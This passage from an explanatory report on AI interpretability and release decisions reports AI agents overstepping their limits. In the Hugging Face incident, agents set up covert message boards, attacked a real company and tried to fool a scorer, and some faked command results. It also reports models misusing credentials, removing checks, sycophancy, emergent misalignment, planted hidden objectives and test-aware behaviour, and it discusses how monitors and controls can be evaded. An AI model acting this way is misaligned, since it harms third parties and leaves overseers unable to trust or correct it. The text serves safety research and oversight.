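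The post's author hopes OpenAI is wrong about the cause. A company can abandon a design or correct a mistake in training, but if monitorability falls simply because models become more capable, every developer will face the same problem.

Many critics are more worried about what comes next than about Astra. Kahn reports that several safety experts expect other companies to copy recurrent depth and take it further, until models do all their reasoning without text. Ryan Greenblatt, who had read the news story but not yet the system card, called the report possibly "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had helped investigate an attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face in July, and his concern was that the investigators had relied heavily on chains of thought. Even then, he noted that Astra's use of the technique seemed limited. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures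 Project, a forecasting group, was reassured by Pachocki's statement about depth but still wanted companies to go no further. Korbak and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, have called for an agreement between companies to keep reasoning readable.

### What Claude's reasoning leaves out

Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, was among the best models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and completing side tasks covertly. thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 has even stronger covert abilities, but that Anthropic doesn't think they invalidate its safety arguments.

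A model's actions can also contradict its written reasoning, in which case the reasoning is a poor guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic tested whether an earlier model, Mythos Preview, would continue an attempt to undermine research if the record showed that the attempt had already begun. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a later version continued in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its outputs were much more likely to contradict its chain of thought.

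A model's chain of thought provides some evidence of how often it suspects that it is being tested. This matters because a model might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Exame describes an OpenAI study from November in which six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in the study's sample of real use.

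But a model can treat a situation as a test without writing that it does, so Anthropic also looked for signs of this inside Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator used interpretability tools to review records of the model's behaviour, and a judge scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of the records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

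Such readings could reveal influences that the chain of thought leaves out, but they don't prove them, because the score reflects a judge's opinion about what caused a choice. Intervening on the relevant activations would be a stronger test. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much test awareness alters Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

### Can a model report what is happening inside it?

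If a model could observe its own activations, developers might be able to ask it about influences it hadn't written down. The difficulty is checking the reply, since a model can produce a convincing description of its thoughts by imitating human ones. In 2025, Jack Lindsey, who had also worked on tracing Haiku's answers, published a test that gets around this by placing a known "thought" in the model. The method, called concept injection, has three steps:

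1. Find the pattern of activations for a concept. For capital letters, the researchers can run the model on a text in capitals and on the same text in normal type, then subtract the second set of activations from the first.
2. Add this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation.
3. Tell the model that researchers sometimes inject thoughts, and ask whether it notices one and what the thought is about.

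In symbols, the first two steps are:

- v = h(capitals) − h(normal)
- new activations = h + s × v

Here h is a list of activations, v is the concept's pattern and s is the strength of the injection. The model does not detect the injection if s is too low, and writes nonsense if s is too high.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, detected and correctly named an injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 runs without an injection, so its correct answers weren't just lucky guesses. It could also report an injection before writing anything about the concept, which means it wasn't simply inferring this from its own text.

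Later tests suggest that this ability is real but fragile. Hahami and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, which also succeeded 20% of the time. But the model did badly when they changed the question slightly, for example by asking it to choose the injected concept from a list. It was better at judging the strength of an injection on a four-point scale, with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

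This ability fails four times out of five under the best conditions, so it is not a reliable way to find out why a model gave an answer. Naming one unusually strong concept, which requires a model to detect that something is active, is also easier than explaining an answer. To explain how it added 36 and 59, for example, Claude would have to report several calculations that ran at the same time and how their results combined.

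## Explaining misbehaviour after it happened

A model's account of what happens inside it is unreliable, so a developer whose model has misbehaved needs other evidence of the cause. OpenAI has looked for causes in a model's training, its features, and records of what it wrote and did. These methods answer different questions, and a developer can sometimes fix a fault without answering any of them.

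### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI published two accounts of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within a week. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called that account "relatively thin", but compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage.

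That longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the training could have gone wrong. Several reward signals are used to rate the model's responses during reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

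An example with made-up scores shows how that could happen. Suppose a user shares a bad business plan, and the total reward is a weighted average of two signals:

| Reply | Main signal | User ratings | Total with weights of 90% and 10% | Total with weights of 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Flattery | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Each signal's score for each reply stays the same, but under the new weights the flattering reply gets the higher combined score. OpenAI published no real scores or weights. It called its explanation an early assessment and named changes to memory and the use of fresher data as other possible contributors. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Retraining the model without the user ratings would have tested the explanation, but neither account mentions such a test.

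OpenAI's checks missed the fault for several reasons. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the small group of users who had tried it liked it. That trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which the new reward signal also encouraged.

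Neither account describes what changed inside GPT-4o. We don't know which features became more active, or whether the flattery and the encouragement of impulsive decisions had the same internal cause. OpenAI later traced some undesirable endorsements of users' beliefs to a "provocative" feature, but it didn't say that the model it studied was the April update.

The explanation for the flattery is a reason to be careful with rewards for approval, but it doesn't predict which combination of changes will cause the next fault. A year later, another reward had an unintended effect. The Deep Feed's *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop* (2026) reports that OpenAI had rewarded a "Nerdy" personality, and that the reward signal scored answers with creature metaphors higher than equivalent answers without them. The habit spread through training data, and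 models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins too often. This explanation is more specific than the one for flattery, because anyone with the reward signal can test it by scoring two answers that differ only in the metaphor. Outsiders don't have the signal, so they have to rely on OpenAI's account in both cases.

OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o without knowing what had gone wrong in the new one. It also planned to test future updates for sycophancy, which required only a description of the fault. But its plan to change how it weighs feedback will help only if OpenAI identified the cause correctly.

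### The toxic persona

Training history is a less satisfying explanation for a fault when the training data has no obvious connection with it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short extra round of training, known as fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They found that this made the model give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The training data readily explains why the model would write insecure code, but not why it would recommend crimes.

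In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the reason in GPT-4o's activations. They first showed that the effect also occurs outside code, by fine-tuning copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, one copy told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

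The researchers then searched for features that could explain the change, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features that they had trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer:

1. They ran the original model and the misaligned copies on 44 test prompts. For each feature, they subtracted its average activation in the original from its average activation in the copies.
2. They selected 1,000 features based on how much their activations had increased.
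3. They added each feature's pattern to the original model's activations while it answered the prompts, and kept the ten that made it most misaligned. They limited the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.
4. They read texts that strongly activated these ten features and gave each feature a name.

The most effective feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters and is also strongly active on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character. It ranked only tenth by increase, so measuring which features had changed most would not have been enough to find it. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

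Adding the toxic persona's pattern to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting the pattern from the misaligned copies suppressed their misalignment. This is much better evidence of a cause than OpenAI offered for the flattery, because the researchers both added and subtracted the suspected cause, and the behaviour changed each time.

The researchers propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, some of them unpleasant. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the unpleasant characters because they are more likely to give it. A character who gives dangerous car advice might also recommend robbing a bank, so the model starts to behave badly on other subjects too. Reasoning models provide some support for this. After the researchers rewarded versions of o3-mini for wrong answers, some of those models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their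 chains of thought.

### Warning signs and cures

Explanations like the toxic persona feature can give early warning of misbehaviour, at least in models similar to those the researchers used to find the feature. When they mixed correct and incorrect training data, the feature's activation rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tasks. That copy also scored 0% on the misalignment test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

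Reducing the misalignment did not require the feature or any knowledge of personas. Retraining on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of the copy trained on insecure code to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The researchers warn that light retraining may not work for other kinds of misalignment.

Much of the behaviour also remains unexplained. Amplifying the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods. No single feature's effect matched the mix of bad behaviours in any of the misaligned copies. Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the features produce behaviour, and suggest that explaining it may require analysing circuits. They know that adding the pattern leads to bad answers, but not which later parts of the model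 use it.

They also had an easier task than someone investigating an unexpected failure, because they knew which behaviour they were looking for, had prompts that revealed it, and could compare models before and after a brief, narrow round of training. To see how much these advantages helped, they repeated the first step with only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but the researchers don't know how they would have tested which features mattered without a measure of the bad behaviour. GPT-4o's flattery would have been harder to investigate this way, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy at the time of release.

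### Checking the persona account

GPT-4o's weights are private, so outsiders can't examine the toxic persona itself, but they can look for similar features in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues did this with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Amplifying single features made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of cases, and steering misaligned models the other way brought them almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits OpenAI's suggestion that the personas come from ordinary training text.

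Another objection is that a feature found by comparing a model before and after it began misbehaving may merely describe the result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a persona pattern before any harmful fine-tuning. It also compares this pattern with random ones, which matters because a strong enough push in almost any direction might disturb a model.

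Researchers agree less on what fine-tuning does to the personas. According to OpenAI, it strengthens bad ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that it may damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart. The paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep its characters distinct. If the model still became harmful, the damage would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

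### Reading the agents' records

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must use a particular software flaw to obtain a secret piece of text. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

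OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research search its records to find out why agents taking a test attacked a company. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack on Hugging Face to a mistaken belief. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They soon found another way to work out the flags, but thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting the flags. The agents' actions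 alone would not have revealed this mistake, and an investigator without their messages or chains of thought might have concluded that they were just stealing answers.

METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
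| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully and believes the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

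OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* instead emphasises agents' attempts to cheat by finding solutions online. Both accounts could be partly right, since 97 agents were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or transcripts. But they suggest different precautions, because hiding the solutions would do little to stop an agent that already has its flag and wants to know whether using it will be detected. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

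### How far to trust the motives

The role of the impossible tasks is better established than the agents' exact motives, because the evidence for it doesn't depend on interpreting the agents' reasoning. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

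There is also good evidence that the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. METR found many that wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. At least one agent refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious.

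The detailed account of motives is less certain. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR's researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Since the same model had taken part in the attack, the researchers could not rule out that it misled them on purpose, though they saw no sign of this. Agents had also faked the results of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments. Chains of thought can also leave out what decided an action, so the table shows the reasons the agents wrote down, not how much each reason influenced them.

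### Where the habits came from

A motive explains why an agent attacked Hugging Face on a particular day, but not why it was willing to. To explain that willingness, OpenAI's researchers searched the chains of thought from past training runs and found that the training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward.

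During part of one training run for the internal model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to access. Their unauthorised messages to each other did not become much more common, but more of them were serious, such as those sharing data they shouldn't have. OpenAI believes the messaging began as a side effect of training models to cooperate through an official tool.

This explanation has better evidence than the one for GPT-4o's flattery, because OpenAI found specific rewarded episodes and a trend over time. But the trend doesn't prove that the rewards caused the habit, because agents might also probe more systems as they become more capable. OpenAI could test this by training a comparison model without those rewards, though that would be expensive. METR could not settle the question because its investigation excluded the incidents in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging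 Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the causes.

### Would it happen again?

OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a long time, and messages from other agents. This explanation is useful for prediction, since similar behaviour should be more likely wherever the three occur together. But earlier signs make it harder to accept that the combination was so unexpected. Several researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI also knew in late May that models in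 testing were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks when they used the software and instructions from its products. So instructions and tools could largely suppress whatever habits the models had learned. Because the experiments changed the software and instructions together, they don't show which made the difference. They also don't show whether the effect would last if a model faced an impossible task for several days.

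Outsiders could check more of this explanation than of the one for GPT-4o's flattery, but OpenAI set the conditions. The three researchers had six days at the company. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and allowed them to quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning. METR believes these limits hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also admits that it considered how its editing decisions might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a forum post of METR's report, calls for investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. OpenAI's own report is harder to assess because it contains essentially no direct quotations of the models' reasoning, as *OpenAI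 Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out.

Most of OpenAI's immediate fixes do not depend on knowing why the agents misbehaved. Isolating tests better and stopping them faster should help whether an agent is looking for solutions, information about the scorer or something else. OpenAI's changes to training, such as penalising models that exploit weaknesses in scoring, depend more on whether it has identified the right habits.

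OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of chains of thought. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This monitoring depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing. GPT-6 Astra writes down less than GPT-5.6 Sol, so both the monitors and future investigators may have less to read.

### Incidents at Anthropic

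Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. A mistake unique to OpenAI is therefore a less likely explanation for such behaviour, although all three companies could have made similar mistakes in training.

It is important to know whether a Claude model believed the system it attacked was part of the test. If this isn't clear from the transcript, Anthropic could look for signs of test awareness inside the model, as it did with Mythos 5.2. It could also recreate the incident, suppress the internal activity that represents "this is a test", and see whether Claude still attacks. Outsiders would need Claude's weights to repeat the experiment.

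Anthropic would need to know whether the model knew the company was real to choose the right training. A model that mistakes a real company for an exercise has to learn to tell the difference, but one that knows the company is real and attacks anyway has a more serious problem. Anthropic could keep its tests away from real systems without knowing which was the case.

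## Deciding whether a model is safe to release

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge behaviour that nobody has seen yet, whereas investigators of the attack on Hugging Face knew which behaviour they had to explain. Developers rely mostly on tests, but some researchers argue that no amount of testing is enough unless the developer also understands how the model works internally.

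### The argument from the limits of testing

The argument has five steps:

1. Developers can test a model in only a tiny share of the situations it will meet.
2. A model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it.
3. Good behaviour in tests therefore has several explanations. The model may be safe, it may have a fault that no test triggered, or it may behave well only when it suspects that someone is checking.
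4. Only knowledge of the model's internal procedures can show which explanation is correct.
5. So without that knowledge, testing cannot establish that a model is safe.

Developers accept that tests cover few situations. In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI writes that nobody can put a model in every possible environment. It had recently paused access to a model trained for long tasks, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The model had failed in new ways during limited internal use, and the existing evaluations had not captured these failures.

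Statistics can still get a lot out of a small sample. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n randomly chosen test conversations all go well is:

- Chance of a clean result = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model's failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Software can run that many short tests, but a service with a million conversations a day could still average up to 100 bad ones daily.

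The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. To make the tests more realistic, OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has new models continue them. It also built tests from the long-running model's failures and found that improving the model's performance on these tests made it safer in use. Neither method helps much with situations that no one has encountered before.

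There is good evidence that models recognise tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. But recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. OpenAI studied models that often engage in "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how someone will evaluate them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Perhaps a model is more willing to get around a warning it thinks is part of a puzzle. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model believes the test is for. The test was still useful for comparing models, because those that scored better on it also tended to do better in real use.

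Tests are weaker evidence of safety when a model recognises them more often. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is an impostor, which behaves well whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognise. The model then passes 100 tests in a row.

| Tests an impostor would recognise | Chance that an impostor passes all 100 | Chance that this model is an impostor |
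|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 61% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

Passing the tests is still strong evidence that the model is safe if an impostor would recognise 95% of them, but it is no evidence if an impostor would recognise them all. Real tests are probably less informative than the first row suggests, because a model that recognises one test will often recognise others like it.

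The fourth step is the weakest. Knowledge of internal procedures could help tell the explanations apart, but researchers gather most internal evidence on particular prompts too. An attribution graph for one question doesn't show what a model will do with another. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* describes the hope that a full circuit diagram would let people predict a model's behaviour in new situations. Such a diagram would overcome the limits of testing, but nobody has one for a commercial model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* considers behavioural safety measures too weak against a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, but it also doubts that current mechanistic methods are enough.

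A developer that is uncertain why a model behaves well can also limit what the model can do. And the argument applies only to decisions to release a model. A failed test can be reason enough to hold one back, even if nobody understands the failure. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

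### Medicines, aircraft and people

People often reply that we trust many things without fully understanding them. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades, though pharmacologists still debate how it relieves pain. Regulators approve a medicine mainly because trials show that it works and that its risks are acceptable.

People can have good reason to trust a medicine without knowing how it works. But drug trials are informative because the patients resemble those who will take the medicine later, and because a drug works the same way whether or not it is being tested. Trials also miss rare side effects, which doctors discover only after approval. The comparison therefore supports releasing a model gradually and watching it closely, but it doesn't address the worry that a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

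Aircraft support this reply less well. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the calculation above, showing this through flight tests alone would take three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead rely on what they know about the parts, such as how metal weakens and whether two systems can fail together. AI developers lack this kind of knowledge about their models.

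People are the closest comparison, because they can also recognise a test and behave better during it. Banks guard against theft without examining their cashiers' brains. They check references, start new staff with small sums, require two signatures for large ones and audit the books. AI developers can copy most of these precautions. However, cashiers have different characters and are unlikely to all steal on the same day, whereas copies of a model share the same weights, so a situation that leads one copy to misbehave may do the same to thousands. Copies may also be poor at checking each other's work.

 

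The reply is strongest when mistakes are small or reversible. It weakens as developers give models more access to systems where a single mistake could do lasting damage.

### An audit with a planted objective

Anthropic has tested whether investigators can find a bad objective that a model conceals. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have one, then asked other researchers to investigate. The objective was to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even where their preferences were mistaken. The training had three stages:

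1. The model read invented documents which claimed that reward models have 52 odd preferences. One was for recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs there.
2. The researchers rewarded the model for acting on some of these preferences.
3. They trained it not to reveal the objective.

The model also acted on preferences it had only read about. This is good evidence of a general objective, because a habit of adding chocolate to recipes would not by itself lead to the other behaviours.

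Four teams then had three days to investigate, without knowing the objective or how the model had acquired it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

The successful teams combined several methods. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to reward models' preferences, which helped investigators find the invented documents. Teams also searched the training data directly and tried prompts designed to get around the model's concealment, such as having it write the user's side of a conversation.

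The game shows that access matters, but the fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data, so its failure doesn't show how much looking inside a model helps compared with reading its training data. If an objective emerged by accident, there might also be no documents about it for a text search to find.

The teams had only one model to investigate, so the game did not measure false alarms. Suppose auditors flag 90% of models with a bad objective and 20% of those without one, and that one model in 20 has a bad objective. Out of 100 models, they would on average flag 4.5 correctly and 19 wrongly. Fewer than one in five flagged models would have a bad objective, so a flag would be a weak reason to cancel a release.

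OpenAI now uses AI agents to audit models from the outside. The agents change a task or its environment, observe how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. OpenAI reports that the agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Outside auditing can therefore find serious misbehaviour, although a model's objectives are harder to identify than its actions.

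### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic used internal evidence to question its own test results when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. According to the system card, the model's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The model may therefore have scored well because it recognized the test.

To investigate, Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns of activations that represent the idea that a situation is a test, then suppressed them and repeated some of the evaluations. Nanda cited this work in his talk on pragmatic interpretability. In some cases, the model misbehaved more often with the patterns suppressed, so its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising tests. Anthropic still judged the model to be better aligned than earlier Claude models, and released it.

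This experiment is a way to estimate how the model would behave if it did not recognize a test, which is hard to learn from ordinary testing. But suppressing a pattern may also disturb other parts of the model's computation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases normally, in 6% with test awareness suppressed, and in 3% when researchers suppress a random pattern of the same strength. Only three of the four extra percentage points would be evidence about test awareness. The researchers may also have missed some of the ways the model represents a test.

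The problem had grown by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model's system card reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had found high levels of test awareness in an early version. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic's own assessment combined behavioural tests with methods that examine the model's internal workings, such as attribution graphs.

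As described earlier, Anthropic again found signs of test awareness inside Claude Mythos 5.2. The effect of this awareness on the model's behaviour was unclear, so the finding was more a reason for caution about the test results than a reason to trust them.

OpenAI's system cards for its GPT-6.2 models concentrate on behaviour. According to OpenAI, they cover whether agents get around explicit restrictions, hide obstacles from users, take destructive actions or obey unauthorised requests from other agents. The GPT-6 Astra card also included the monitorability tests described earlier. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes, which read a model's activations, as the first layer of monitoring after the company starts using a model internally. A probe's finding can prompt a closer look at an agent, but that is different from showing that the model was safe to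 release.

Google DeepMind has relied on another kind of argument, based on what a model is unable to do. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues tested whether models could get around oversight and reason about their own circumstances. They argued that a model that fails these tests is very unlikely to cause severe harm by scheming, and they found no concerning levels of either ability in the models of the time. This argument doesn't require knowing how a model works internally, but it no longer holds once models pass the tests. It also assumes that models are trying to pass. The probes that Google added to Gemini in 2026 do use internal evidence, but they detect dangerous requests from users, so they provide little evidence about Gemini's own aims.

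### Safety cases

A safety case brings together the evidence for releasing a model, including test results, monitoring and limits on access. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied it to advanced AI, arguing that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

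Explaining why a model is safe to release is different from explaining how it arrives at its answers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several arguments a developer could make, including that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one. Evidence about the model's internal workings matters most for the argument from trustworthiness, because a trustworthy model and one that behaves well only when observed can give the same test results.

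A safety case based on controls might combine three estimates. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in 1 of 100,000 tasks, monitors miss 10% of attempts, and the barriers around the model fail to stop 5% of those. If these failures are independent, the rate of harm is:

- 1/100,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1 in 20 million tasks

But the failures may not be independent, because a model that can hide its plan from the monitors may also be good at getting through the barriers. If the monitors missed 90% of its attempts and the barriers failed half the time, the rate would be about 1 in 220,000 tasks, or 90 times higher. Reading activations could help by giving the developer a monitor that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

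Developers had adopted parts of this approach by 2025. *All the lab's AI safety plans* describes Anthropic's commitment to make an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Internal bodies review release decisions. At OpenAI, for example, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee.

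OpenAI has since extended the idea to decisions before release. In August 2026, it held back its largest planned round of reinforcement learning to gather "more evidence of alignment", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports. The following month it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented safety cases as a new process, with a safety review before each stage of a model's development. Earlier reviews matter because a model can do damage before any customer uses it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

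OpenAI says it bases its decisions on evaluations, observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing. It plans to make auditing by AI agents a core source of evidence for its safety cases. A developer can collect all of this evidence without knowing how the model works internally. Evidence about the model's internal workings could strengthen a safety case, but OpenAI does not describe it as a requirement.

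Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei also wants legislation under which companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training new frontier models or using them internally. Independent organisations would test the models, and regulators could block a release or internal training if they judged the risks unacceptable. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, without waiting for a fuller explanation of how its models work.

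### Can internal methods find most problems?

In April 2025, Amodei set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also expected examinations resembling brain scans to become a key part of testing the most capable models. The following month, Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that researchers should not expect interpretability to be that reliable. He said that their tools miss some of what a model represents, and that failing to find deception does not show that there is none. He thought purely behavioural methods were unreliable too, and recommended using both approaches as layers of protection.

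The two positions conflict less than their wording suggests. A tool that found nine out of ten problems would meet Amodei's goal even if the one it missed was deception. But a developer deciding whether to release a powerful model cares most about the problems that could do the most harm, and a model that hides its aims may be among the hardest to examine.

Later results give some support to both. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal during reward hacking and probes that detect it. But a probe for one known problem doesn't show that researchers could find an unknown one. *The Story So Far*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, notes that maps of features have generally done no better than simpler methods at tasks such as detecting lies. According to Hyperdimensional, Chris Olah of Anthropic has also warned that much of what is inside a network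 may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". If so, researchers who scanned a model and found no problems could not know how much they had missed.

Progress towards Amodei's goal is also hard to measure, because nobody has a full list of a model's problems. Researchers could estimate it by repeating the auditing game. If they planted 100 different faults and auditors found 90, the detection rate would be 90% for faults of that kind. Including models without planted faults would show how often auditors raise false alarms. The detection rate might be lower for faults that arise by accident, which could be less distinct than those that researchers design.

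In December 2026, Anthropic confirmed that its interpretability team had changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models' thinking at other levels of detail. Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier.

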